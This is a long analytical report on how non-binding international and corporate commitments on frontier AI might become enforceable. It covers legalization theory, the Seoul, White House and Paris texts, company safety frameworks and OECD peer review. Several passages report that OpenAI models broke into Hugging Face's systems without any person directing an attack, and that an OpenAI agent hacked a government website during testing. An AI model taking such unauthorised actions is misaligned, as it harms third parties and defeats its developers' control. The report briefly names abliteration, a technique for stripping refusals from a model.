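# How non-binding international commitments on frontier AI could become enforceable

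## What makes an international commitment binding, and what gives it force

Soft law refers to international texts, such as declarations, guidelines and codes of conduct, that set out how governments or companies should behave without creating a legal duty. Hard law, such as treaties, statutes and regulations, does create one. Most of what governments have agreed with each other about frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) is soft law. Pasqua's *Bridging Soft and Hard Law in AI Governance* reviews the main texts, including the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies; a recommendation on AI ethics from UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture; and a code of conduct for developers from the G7 group of large economies. None of them carries a legal penalty, so compliance depends on reputation, public scrutiny and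 the controls companies choose to impose on themselves.

International commitments on bank capital, money laundering and the export of weapons technology began as non-binding, like those on frontier AI, but breaking some of them now has serious consequences. In this process, called hardening, a non-binding commitment comes to carry a legal duty or a material penalty for breach. Creating a legal duty and penalizing a breach are separate tasks, though people often talk as if they were one.

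### Binding without penalties, penalties without a treaty

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) classes it as legally binding and quite precise, but as delegating almost no legal authority. No court or inspectorate has the job of ruling on a breach. Each party may also decide for itself whether extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, and withdraw if they have. A government that tested a nuclear bomb in the air while still a party would break international law, but the other parties would have to decide for themselves how to respond, if at all.

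The World Bank, which lends to governments for development projects, shows the reverse. It has detailed policies of its own on environmental impact assessment and the treatment of indigenous peoples. These are internal policies, and a country that never borrows from the Bank owes them nothing. But the Bank writes them into its loan agreements, and at that point, as Abbott and colleagues explain, they become legally binding. An Inspection Panel supervises compliance, often after private complaints. A government that wants the money has to take the policies along with it. (The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that writes standards against money laundering, is the best-known case of a non-binding standard with penalties behind it.)

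Legal form still matters because it gives injured states a remedy. A state that breaches a treaty owes them reparation, and if it fails to provide it, they may retaliate proportionately. Under a non-binding text, governments can only complain and apply political pressure. But according to Abbott and colleagues, only injured states may bring a legal claim. That rule suits a broken tariff promise better than a skipped safety test, which may injure nobody until something goes wrong.

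Even the hardest international law depends on someone being willing to enforce it. Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard vs. Soft Law*, treat international trade law as the closest to the ideal type of hard law, but note that the World Trade Organization has no independent power to enforce it. If the losing government does not comply, a panel authorises the winning government to impose the penalty itself by withdrawing trade concessions of equivalent value.

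Abbott and colleagues say that more research is needed on how much a commitment's legal form affects behaviour, at least where no strong third party backs the rules. Their best evidence that it does is indirect. Governments take great care over whether a text is binding, so they presumably believe that it matters.

### Obligation, precision and delegation

International commitments range widely, from a vague communiqué to a treaty with a court. Abbott and colleagues place them on three scales, which they collectively call legalization.

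*Obligation* is the extent to which states owe a legal duty, so that others can judge their conduct by the rules and procedures of international law. The strongest duties are unconditional, such as the rule that an embassy's archives are inviolable at all times and in all places. Duties with escape clauses are weaker, and language about "endeavouring" or "taking steps" is weaker still. Obligation is weakest in texts where states expressly deny any intent to bind themselves, as governments did at the 1992 Rio conference when they put "Non-Legally Binding" in the title of their principles on forests.

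*Precision* is how unambiguously the rules define the conduct they require or forbid. Rules range from those that leave only narrow questions of interpretation to those worded so loosely that nobody could determine whether conduct complies. The duty to "provide for high labor standards" in a side agreement to the North American trade treaty is quite imprecise.

*Delegation* is how much authority third parties have to interpret and apply the rules, settle disputes and perhaps make further rules. It is measured on two scales. Dispute settlement ranges from pure political bargaining, through mediation and arbitration, to courts that issue binding decisions. Running the agreement ranges from providing a forum for negotiation, through monitoring and publicity, to issuing binding regulations with central enforcement.

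In principle each scale can vary independently, but a high score on one can make up for a low score on another. For example, the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids "conspiracies in restraint of trade". The phrase is vague, but the law works because courts have spent more than a century deciding what it means. International agreements seldom have such courts, so the governments that a vague rule is supposed to restrain usually interpret it themselves. Precision therefore matters more in international agreements than in domestic law.

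An invented example shows how the scoring works. Suppose that twenty governments sign this at a summit:

> We will work to ensure that developers assess their most capable AI models for severe risks before release and take appropriate measures. We will meet every year to discuss progress. This declaration is not legally binding.

Now suppose that the same governments later tighten the text but still refuse to make it a treaty.

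| | Pledge as signed | Tightened pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Obligation | Lowest rung: express denial of intent to be bound | No change |
| Precision | Near the bottom: each signatory decides what "severe" and "appropriate" mean | High: a developer gives a public testing institute access to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, at least 30 days before release |
| Delegation | Lowest rung: a yearly meeting | Middle: a secretariat monitors the handovers and publishes the names of developers that missed one |

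The original version belongs in the bottom row of the eight combinations that Abbott and colleagues list, alongside the G7. The tightened version resembles Agenda 21, the long, detailed environmental programme from Rio, which they put in the fourth row while warning that the order is only indicative. The tightened version is no more binding than the original, but it sets a clear test for compliance, which is whether the developer handed the model over on time.

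Strong delegation, to judges or something close to them, almost never goes together with low obligation, so the most that can realistically be expected for a non-binding AI pledge is an administrative body that checks compliance and publishes its findings. Precise rules also don't always restrain behavior. If drivers already do 50 miles an hour, a limit of 55 changes nothing, while an instruction to "drive slowly" might slow them down. A numerical threshold that every AI company already meets would likewise change nothing.

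### Depth and review

*Form and Substance in International Agreements* (Raustiala, 2005) divides agreements up differently, in a way that makes the speed-limit problem central. It separates legal form (whether the text is binding), substance (how far a state must depart from what it was already doing) and the structure of review (what provision there is for monitoring conduct and dealing with breaches). The three scales of legalization deliberately leave out substance, since a treaty and a declaration can contain the same words. Anyone asking whether a commitment changes behaviour has to consider substance as well.

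A legally binding agreement can provide for less review than a non-binding one. In 2002 the United States and Russia signed a binding treaty to cut their strategic nuclear arsenals, but their presidents had already announced the cuts, and the treaty had no verification system of its own. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, Western and Soviet-bloc governments made non-binding promises, including one to respect human rights, and agreed to hold follow-up meetings, where Western delegations later raised the Soviet bloc's record.

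Raustiala also disputes the idea that obligation comes in degrees. He accepts that substance and review vary by degree, but treats a text as either binding or not, and he notes that negotiators rarely if ever label an agreement "soft law". Shaffer and Pollack sensibly reply that a judge must decide whether a signed text is binding, but negotiators drafting one can weaken or strengthen a promise in many ways, so for them obligation does come in degrees. The negotiator's view is more useful here because people harden commitments deliberately and over time.

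Shaffer and Pollack also quote Raustiala's earlier work distinguishing compliance, which means only that conduct matches the rule, from effectiveness, which means that the rule caused the conduct. Compliance may be high just because governments promised what they were going to do anyway, so a claim that a standard "worked" needs a comparison with what would have happened without it.

### Why governments choose soft law

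Governments often choose a declaration over a treaty for practical reasons rather than out of insincerity. Lipson (1991) describes treaties as devices for making promises credible, because a state stakes its national reputation on keeping them. Informal agreements are useful because they avoid putting that reputation at stake. Governments can conclude them quickly and quietly, skip the fight over ratification at home, and change or drop them later. They can be used even when the stakes are high, as when Washington and Moscow ended the Cuban missile crisis by informal agreement.

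Defenders of soft law, whose arguments Shaffer and Pollack collect, add that it intrudes less on sovereignty and accommodates differences between countries better. Companies, regulators and other bodies that cannot sign treaties can use it directly. They also argue that soft law lets governments learn as they go when the facts are uncertain, and that governments may promise more when they need not worry about enforcement. However, governments also risk little by making an ambitious promise that nobody can enforce.

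Guzman and Meyer (2010) argue in *International Soft Law* that states may also choose softer commitments because sanctions between states usually cause a net loss. A trade penalty, for example, hurts the country that imposes it as well as its target. Harder law brings heavier sanctions, which deter some breaches but make the remaining ones more damaging for everyone involved. If enough breaches would happen anyway, states are better off with the softer commitment.

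The case for hard law is mostly that it deters cheating. According to Shaffer and Pollack, states tend to prefer it where cooperation is very valuable and opportunism is both tempting and damaging. Legal form is only one way to deter cheating. Guzman (2003) lists treaty status, mandatory dispute resolution and monitoring as separate "design elements", each of which increases what a state loses by violating an agreement.

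The theory does not settle whether governments should prefer hard or soft law for frontier AI, because the technology seems to fit the case for both. A developer that skips safety work gains time on rivals that continue theirs, which is a textbook reason to use hard law. But the technology also changes faster than diplomats can amend a treaty, and soft law is the standard answer to that problem.

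### Soft law as an obstacle

Writers on AI governance tend to see soft law as a first step. Wallach, Reuel and Kaspersen say in *Given the Absence of Hard Law, the Roles for Soft Law Functions* that a treaty would be preferable but the world cannot wait for one. They add that non-binding instruments let states try out commitments before formalising them.

Shaffer and Pollack think this account is incomplete. Governments unhappy with an existing agreement may promote a new text to undermine it or make it less clear, and if they lack the support for a new treaty, they use soft law instead. The international system makes this easy because it has many overlapping forums, so a government that is losing in one can take its case to another where it has more support. Soft and hard law tend to build on each other when powerful states agree, but those states are more likely to use one against the other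 when they disagree, especially if the choice of rule decides who gains and who loses.

Binding rules and non-binding forums can damage each other. Binding rules become less certain when governments can cite a rival set of principles. A forum that produces non-binding principles loses the openness that made it useful once its output has consequences elsewhere, because delegates stop sharing information and start bargaining over every word. Trying to make AI commitments enforceable may therefore spoil the talks that produced them.

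The support for these claims consists of hypotheses with worked examples, chiefly the long dispute between the United States and the European Union over genetically modified foods. The examples show that this happens, but not how often. Shaffer and Pollack's main argument is about soft law used against law already in force. The worry for frontier AI would go further, because a government that wants no binding rule at all can cite a voluntary code as proof that none is needed.

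### Four questions

None of these works offers a single test of whether a commitment has force, so the four questions below, drawn from them, serve as a working test. The same questions must be answered for frontier AI under every route to enforcement in the sections that follow.

1. Is the duty precise enough to be broken?
2. Can outsiders see a breach?
3. Can someone impose a cost that the offender cannot avoid?
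4. Do those able to impose it want to?

The four questions don't include whether the text is legally binding. Binding status can help an agreement satisfy them, for instance by giving an injured state a lawful way to retaliate, but the World Bank's policies show that breaking a commitment can have consequences without it. Nobody has tested the four questions together on a sample of agreements, so answering yes to all four is a reason to expect force, not a guarantee.

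A vague duty can still be precise enough if a trusted body has the authority to interpret it, as American courts do for antitrust law. Any check of precision should also cover how much the duty requires beyond what the parties already do, because even a precise duty can be worthless if it requires nothing new.

Agreements differ greatly in how visible compliance is. Raustiala (2010), in *Information and International Agreements*, finds that some institutions monitor states extensively and intrusively, while others rely on states' own reports, which are often unreliable. Some let private parties make claims about a state's performance. Visibility also depends on what is being regulated. Other countries can measure the fallout from a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere, which is part of why the 1963 test ban treaty could manage without inspectors, but they can't detect from outside that a company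 skipped a safety test.

The words "cannot avoid" matter because governments can avoid many penalties in practice. A government that dislikes the World Bank's conditions can borrow elsewhere if another lender is willing, so the Bank has the most leverage over countries with no other lender.

Willingness is the easiest of the four to forget. Retaliation also harms the state that retaliates, and a lender has some reason to overlook a borrower's lapses because its business is lending. If the governments with leverage disagree about the rule, as in Shaffer and Pollack's cases, some of them may not consider the breach wrong.

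The tightened AI pledge from the example is precise enough. Compliance would also be visible, provided that the secretariat can find out which models exist and how much computing went into them. But the only penalty is being named on a public list, which a developer can decide to accept.

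## What governments and companies have promised on frontier AI, and how far they have kept it

Promises about frontier AI have been mostly loose, and the most specific come from companies, not governments. At Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union acknowledged that frontier models could cause catastrophic harm and agreed to cooperate on the risks, but they set no rules for developers. In February 2025, 61 countries and regional blocs signed a broad statement at a summit in Paris, though the United States and Britain refused, as the think tank CSIS recounts in *France's AI Action Summit*. When the summit series reached New Delhi in February 2026, all the commitments were still voluntary.

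Companies have promised more than governments have. Most of the detail is in commitments they signed in Seoul in May 2024, at the White House in September 2026 and in Paris in November 2026.

### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies agreed to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) when Britain and South Korea hosted the second summit, and four more had joined by February 2025. The twenty included nearly every leading American developer, as well as Mistral from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, two organisations from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu from China. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's strongest developers, had not joined.

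Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France. The framework would explain how the company will assess severe risks from its models and what it will do when those risks reach set thresholds. Eight numbered paragraphs then set out what companies should do and disclose.

Under paragraph I, companies promise to assess a model's risks before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. The qualifier matters because a company can use a powerful model internally for months before releasing it to customers.

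In paragraph II, companies promise to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. They also promise to explain how they chose the thresholds, give examples, and monitor how close their models are to them. Governments may offer input, but each company chooses its own thresholds, which need not be numerical. In paragraph III, companies promise to explain how their safeguards, including security for unreleased model weights (the files that contain a trained model), will keep risks below the thresholds.

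In the toughest commitment, paragraph IV, companies promise to keep developing and deploying a model only if they judge that the remaining risk stays below their thresholds and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy it at all. But the company that would have to stop also sets the threshold, runs the assessment and decides whether its safeguards are adequate, so it could satisfy the wording by setting a threshold too high ever to be reached.

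Under paragraphs V and VI, companies keep investing in their ability to carry out the preceding commitments, and assign people and money to the work. Under paragraph VII, they report publicly on how they are carrying out the rest, except where publication would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. They should still share the sensitive material with trusted parties such as their home governments. Under paragraph VIII, they explain how, "if at all", outsiders help assess the risks and the company's adherence to its own framework, so a company could comply by stating that no outsiders are involved.

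The preamble lists eight good practices, such as testing models for dangerous behaviour and reporting their limitations. This list repeats almost word for word one that American companies gave the White House in 2023. The preamble also allows companies to change their approach as the science develops, as long as they announce the change and give reasons.

### A break-in and a "morally binding" pact

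In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, though no person had set out to attack it. In September, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had also hacked an Australian government website during testing (Euronews, *Top AI and tech firms sign 'morally binding' accord to 'self-police' development*, 2026). The Hugging Face break-in prompted that autumn's push for new safety promises, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Duball also cites a New York Times report that OpenAI had ignored concerns its staff raised months earlier about the security of its models.

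At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities after meeting President Trump at the White House. The commitment has four points.

In the internal part, companies promise to monitor what their models can do and how well they are aligned, meaning how reliably the models pursue the goals their developers intend. They also promise to give oversight staff enough power to do their job, and to have controls that should keep models from hacking into technical systems. The promise about hacking seems clearly to be a response to the summer's events. It is also a promise about an outcome, and outsiders can sometimes detect a breach because the victim of a hack may notice.

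Outside auditors will assess the companies against requirements that Duball calls broad, and an independent committee of each company's board will review internal reports on how the controls are working. The board review is new compared with the Seoul commitments, which only required companies to assign responsibility to somebody. However, the agreement sets no consequence for a bad audit finding.

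Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves, but the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. When reporters asked about misuse of the models, Trump said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would respond. Duball points out that he did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices. Trump also continued to oppose federal legislation. The pact is international only in a loose sense, since one government convened six American companies, but those companies develop many of the models that other countries worry about.

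### The Paris Declaration

On 9 November 2026, President Macron gathered about fifty leaders, executives and researchers in Paris and by video, and a smaller number signed a declaration on AI safety and security, known as the Paris Call. The signatories cited earlier efforts as groundwork, including the Seoul commitments, the G7's Hiroshima process (under which companies report on their own practices), and a call for control of frontier models. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reports that leaders from more than twenty countries had issued that call in September, but that France did not sign it.

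The full text of the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published by the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has three main commitments. The signatories first promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, especially cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control over the models. They also promise to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. This would let outsiders compare different companies' test results, which is very difficult now. The declaration sets no date for this promise and names no body responsible for it.

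The next commitment, on responsibility, contains the strongest sentence in the declaration. The signatories "commit to ensure strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities have established or recognised, under the oversight of those authorities and with independent third-party evaluation. This could support enforcement in a country with a demanding standard and a regulator, but signatories have nothing to comply with where no authority has set a standard.

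Developers make several promises of their own under the same heading, and the verbs vary a good deal.

- They *commit* to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks.
- They also commit to support independent evaluation (testing by people outside the company, with enough access to judge the risks), but only where that is "appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and then "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that lets nobody in today could argue that it is consistent with its existing practice.
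- They commit to build mechanisms for shutting down the models they control, including during training and internal use. This is the most concrete duty in the declaration and goes beyond Seoul in naming internal use outright.
- They *acknowledge* the risk that people will strip the safeguards out of openly released models, for instance by "abliteration", a technique that removes a model's tendency to refuse requests. They promise nothing specific about it.
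- They *recognise* the importance of internal monitoring and of reporting lines that protect their own researchers, and are committed to "working on" a clear governance structure with independent oversight.

Governments promise less. They recognise that the law should settle who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders. They do commit to offering confidential channels for employees to report systemic risks without retaliation, and a government that never opened one would clearly have broken that commitment.

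The last of the main commitments concerns warnings. The signatory governments and companies describe rapid alert systems as essential and see value in sharing timely information about serious incidents. But they could not agree that they needed a permanent, common place to report such incidents, even though they had just seen an AI system break into another company's servers. They will instead explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

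The Paris call for AI safety and security is still open to new signatories, and the published lists of signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) names six governments and ten companies. The Dutch list, posted a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but leaves out the Japanese company Sakana AI. The Dutch version and the French presidency's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include "verification" among the priorities that need urgent results, but the Canadian version lacks the word.

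Stanciuc reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, although the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration is too weak. The companies had not agreed on how much risk is too much.

### How the texts score

The table shows how each text scores on obligation, precision and delegation, the three scales from the previous section. The scores are judgements, and the White House text is the hardest to score because its requirements are so broad.

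| | Seoul, May 2024 | White House, September 2026 | Paris, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | Twenty companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Netherlands, Norway; on the Dutch list also Japan, Sierra Leone, UK. Companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Synthesia; on the Canadian list also Sakana AI |
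| Did not sign | DeepSeek, Alibaba | Microsoft, Amazon, any company from outside the United States | United States, China, Google, Meta, Nvidia, xAI |
| Obligation | Lowest rung: expressly voluntary | Very low: "morally binding" | Very low: "we commit", with no legal duty |
| Precision | Mixed: a dated duty to publish, but each company sets its own thresholds | Low: broad audit requirements, plus a specific aim that models should not hack | Low to middling: a clear duty to build shutdown mechanisms among many qualified promises |
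| Delegation | Very low: companies share information with governments "as appropriate" | Low: outside auditors and board committees, with no public body in charge | Low: national authorities oversee compliance where they have standards; no secretariat |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed all three texts. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the Seoul and White House texts but are not on the Paris lists, while Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere signed in Seoul and Paris but not at the White House. No Chinese company signed the Paris or White House text. An attempt to make one of the texts enforceable would therefore start with a different group of companies depending on the text chosen, and would leave out some of the strongest developers.

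Companies are still making new pledges. In early December 2026, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI signed ten Dumfries House Principles, which a British foundation drafted after a meeting with King Charles, as LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. Google and Nvidia are not on the Paris lists, but they are evidently willing to sign some pledges.

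### Did the companies publish their frameworks?

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit is the easiest to check, because it had a deadline and the result was public. When the summit opened on 10 February 2025, a little over half of the twenty companies had published one, counting a draft from xAI. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve in the 2025 editions of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Those missing from its list, including Mistral, Samsung and Zhipu, faced some criticism but no other penalty.

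The count does not show how much the Seoul commitments changed. Anthropic and OpenAI had published frameworks in 2023, and Google DeepMind published its first a few days before the Seoul summit, so the duty to publish required nothing new of these three. The timing of later frameworks is better evidence. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere and G42 all published in the week or so before the deadline, which probably played a part. A precise date and a public list of names seem to have been enough to make several large companies write a framework.

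xAI's draft framework applied only to future models that the company was not yet developing. The company said it would release a revised version within three months, but it missed that deadline and published the final framework in August 2025. This comes close to paper compliance, which means adopting the required rules or documents without changing conduct, at least while the draft covered none of xAI's existing models.

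*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the twelve documents against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. Almost no company had stated in numbers how much risk it would tolerate, or specified the capabilities at which it would pause development, and without those the Seoul promise to stop has no defined trigger. Some of the scores are low because the criteria are demanding, and the companies never promised to match the nuclear industry.

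Some evidence suggests that frameworks affect what companies do. In May 2025 Anthropic released its Claude Opus 4 model with stricter safeguards to stop it from helping with biological and other weapons, because the company could not rule out that the model had reached the relevant threshold in its framework. The safeguards cost money and sometimes block innocent users. However, Anthropic had adopted this policy before the Seoul summit.

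The promise of public transparency led to an open dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google made the model available in March 2025 but did not publish a model card, the customary report on a model's capabilities and safety tests, until some weeks later. That August, sixty British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google had called the early version experimental and maintained that it was keeping its promises. Both positions were defensible, because the Seoul text sets no deadline for reporting after a release and leaves unclear whether an experimental release to the public counts as deployment. The dispute went unresolved because there was no body to interpret the text.

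### Scorecards

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) made the most careful attempt to score a whole set of voluntary promises, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They studied the eight commitments that sixteen companies made to the Biden administration, starting in July 2023. They turned these into a detailed rubric and awarded points for conduct the companies had publicly disclosed. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%.

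Of the eight commitments, companies scored worst on securing model weights against theft, with an average of 17%, and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. The list of good practices in the Seoul preamble closely repeats these commitments, so the study also gives a rough measure of how far companies have followed that part of the Seoul text.

The eleven companies that scored zero on security disclosed nothing that earned a point, but they may still protect their models. Firms have legitimate reasons to keep security measures private, and a company with excellent security that published nothing about it would score the same as a company with no security. Wang and colleagues say that they measure disclosure, and they recommend that companies which make public commitments also publish verifiable evidence of how they meet them.

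The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, publishes the best-known ranking of AI companies on safety, the *AI Safety Index*. It collects evidence on several dozen indicators from public documents and a company survey, and a panel of outside experts uses it to grade the companies. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. xAI, Meta, DeepSeek and Zhipu (by then called Z.ai) received a D, and Alibaba a D-. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of systems that might surpass human abilities.

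The panel's grades reflect how safe a company's practices look to experts, including practices the company never promised to adopt. DeepSeek and Alibaba, for example, receive grades even though they signed nothing at Seoul. The index is therefore useful for comparing how careful developers are, but it is a poor guide to whether they kept their promises, which is what Wang and colleagues studied.

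Neither kind of scorecard captures much of what happens inside a company. OpenAI had the best score in the White House study and shared the top grade in the index, and its models broke into Hugging Face the following summer. The scores may still have been right at the time, since both assessments came out months before the incident, and a company that tests more may also discover and disclose more. But if the New York Times report is right, the useful information in the months before the break-in was in internal emails from worried employees, which scorers working from published documents don't see.

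The scorecards also lack a baseline. The companies that sign tend to be large, rich, Western and already interested in safety, so simply comparing them with non-signatories would mostly measure those differences, and none of the scorecards includes a better comparison. Later counts of published frameworks will not show what the Seoul commitments achieved either, because California law now requires large developers to publish a framework.

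### Frameworks that changed afterwards

A company can keep every promise in its safety framework and still do less than it first promised, because it can rewrite the framework. Three of the leading developers have made their promises depend on what rivals do.

In February 2025, a week before the Paris summit, Google DeepMind warned in its revised Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It reasoned that one company's safeguards do little for society if an equally capable model is available elsewhere without them.

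OpenAI followed in April 2025 with a new version of its Preparedness Framework. It wrote that it might adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks in the world had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, satisfy itself that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. In the same revision, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a risk under the framework because it considered its usage rules and other policies a better way to deal with it.

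Anthropic made the largest change, in February 2026. Since 2023 its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed it not to train or release more dangerous models unless suitable safeguards were ready, even if that meant pausing. The third version dropped this unconditional promise. Anthropic now separates the measures it will take on its own from those it thinks the whole industry should take, and it publishes a roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on risk. It said that it often could not tell from tests whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had been slow to act, and that a single company could not realistically achieve some of the strongest safeguards. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time magazine that stopping training while competitors raced ahead would not help anyone.

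The argument is serious because if a careful developer pauses and a careless one doesn't, the dangerous model gets built anyway, and the careful developer loses whatever influence it had. But if every company reasons this way, the least cautious serious competitor determines how much protection the rest provide, and each company can cite the others as its justification. OpenAI's conditions would slow that process, but OpenAI alone judges whether it has met them.

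The companies' explanations suggest that they would accept a rule that stops everybody. All three describe stopping alone as pointless or costly, and none objects to such a rule. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has been the most vocal in calling for developers to slow down together, according to Duball. The companies risk little by making such statements while no common rule is on offer, and nobody can yet tell whether they would welcome one that blocked a release of their own.

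None of these revisions clearly breaks the Seoul commitments. The signatories reserved the right to change their approach if they publicly explained why, and all three companies did so.

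## Peer review: governments examining one another

Nobody has the job of deciding whether an AI company has kept its Seoul promises. In other fields, governments have partly filled that gap without a court, through peer review. Officials from some governments assess another government's performance against an agreed standard, and the review usually ends in a published report. Many international organisations run such reviews. The OECD's Working Group on Bribery runs one of the most demanding, which Transparency International, an anti-corruption campaign group, calls the "gold standard" of monitoring in its field.

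The Working Group monitors a 1997 convention that requires governments to make it a crime to bribe foreign officials to win business. Fromholz, in *The Fight Against Foreign Bribery*, counts 46 parties: all 38 OECD members and eight others, including Brazil, Russia and South Africa. Unlike the AI commitments, the convention is a binding treaty, but it has no sanctions. If a government ignores it, the others can do little more than review, publish and complain. The convention is therefore a good test of what review can achieve by itself.

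### How a review works

Examiners judge each country against the convention and four related OECD recommendations. Only the convention is legally binding, so the same examiners check compliance with both hard and soft law. The *Phase 4 Monitoring Guide* (OECD, 2023) describes the procedure for the current round of reviews, which began in 2016.

1. The government answers a standard questionnaire and some extra questions about its own situation. The OECD also publishes a call for written evidence from outsiders.
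2. Two other countries act as lead examiners. Each normally sends two experts, ideally including a law enforcement official who has worked on corruption. Every member has to examine two others during the round.
3. The examiners visit for two to four days and question officials, judges, members of parliament, companies and campaigners. The government must produce every official they ask to meet. It may sit in on the sessions with outsiders, but it should not intervene.
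4. OECD staff draft a report, the lead examiners revise it, and the government comments.
5. The whole Working Group debates the draft in three readings and adopts it by "consensus minus one". The country under review can have its objections printed, but it has no veto.
6. The OECD publishes the report. The government must translate at least the summary and recommendations and post them on its own website within two months.
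7. Within two years, the government reports in writing on what it has done about every recommendation. The group then marks each one as implemented, partially implemented or not implemented.

The examiners are practitioners, often from agencies that have been through the same process. The lead examiners for the United States' two-year follow-up, for example, came from Argentina and Britain, and the OECD lists a lawyer from Britain's Serious Fraud Office among them.

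Examiners ask about individual cases as well as statutes, including who allegedly paid whom and what investigators did about it. But a government need not disclose information that its own laws protect, and confidential material stays out of the published report.

If a government keeps falling short, the Working Group can demand more frequent reports, write to the responsible minister, send a delegation of senior officials, issue a critical public statement or repeat the evaluation. It can also warn publicly that other businesses may need to make extra checks on companies from that country. This is probably its strongest measure because exporters would feel it, and exporters can lobby their own government. (The Financial Action Task Force, which reviews countries' controls on money laundering in a similar way, has gone further with public lists.)

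### Britain and the BAE case

In 2004 Britain's Serious Fraud Office, which prosecutes complex economic crime, began investigating whether the arms manufacturer BAE Systems had paid bribes to win contracts from Saudi Arabia. BAE denied the allegation. In December 2006 the office dropped the case, after Saudi representatives threatened to stop cooperating with Britain against terrorism.

This looked like a breach of Article 5 of the convention, which bars governments from letting the possible effect on relations with another state influence a bribery investigation. The British government argued that it was protecting national security, which is different from protecting a diplomatic relationship. In July 2008 the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, ruled that dropping the case was lawful but did not settle what Article 5 means.

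The Working Group had expressed serious concern within weeks of the decision, and in March 2007 it ordered a repeat evaluation of Britain. Its report, published in October 2008, sharply criticised Britain for belonging to the convention for almost ten years without convicting any company of foreign bribery. Parliament had extended the old bribery offences to cover foreign officials in 2001, but the main statutes still dated from between 1889 and 1916. In practice, prosecutors could convict a company only by proving that someone at the very top was involved. The Working Group urged Britain to pass a new law quickly and warned that otherwise development banks and other companies might need to make extra checks on British firms.

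Parliament passed the Bribery Act in April 2010. It created a specific offence of bribing a foreign official and made companies liable for failing to prevent bribery by people acting for them, unless they had adequate procedures in place.

Jongen (2021) argues in *Peer review and compliance with international anti-corruption norms* that the Working Group's threat to blacklist British companies led to an overhaul of the law and the adoption of the Act. But her source for the threat is a Financial Times article from 31 January 2011, nine months after Parliament passed the Act, when the government had delayed bringing it into force. That threat can't have caused the Act's passage, though it may have helped end the delay, and the Act took effect in July 2011. If a threat helped to produce the Act itself, it was the milder warning of October 2008.

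There were many other causes. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, had recommended replacing the old statutes in 1998, and ministers had published a draft bill in 2003 that a parliamentary committee criticised heavily. The dropped investigation had become a scandal in Britain. American prosecutors had also opened their own case against BAE, which pleaded guilty in March 2010 to charges that included making false statements, but not bribery, and was fined $400 million.

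Britain would probably have passed a new bribery law eventually, but the review seems to have brought it forward and influenced its contents, especially on the liability of companies. Britain had already been legally bound by the same treaty duty for a decade, and that had not been enough. Even after the review, the Serious Fraud Office never reopened the Saudi investigation.

Scandals seem to matter a lot in other countries too. Jongen reports that Germany stepped up enforcement after a corruption scandal at the electronics company Siemens. A government under pressure from a scandal can use a list of legal faults and remedies that the examiners have already written. One delegate told her that all they could do was "hope for a large foreign bribery scandal". Perhaps the summer 2026 break-in at Hugging Face could have prompted governments to act on AI in the same way, but no examiners had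 prepared a list.

### When officials feel pressure

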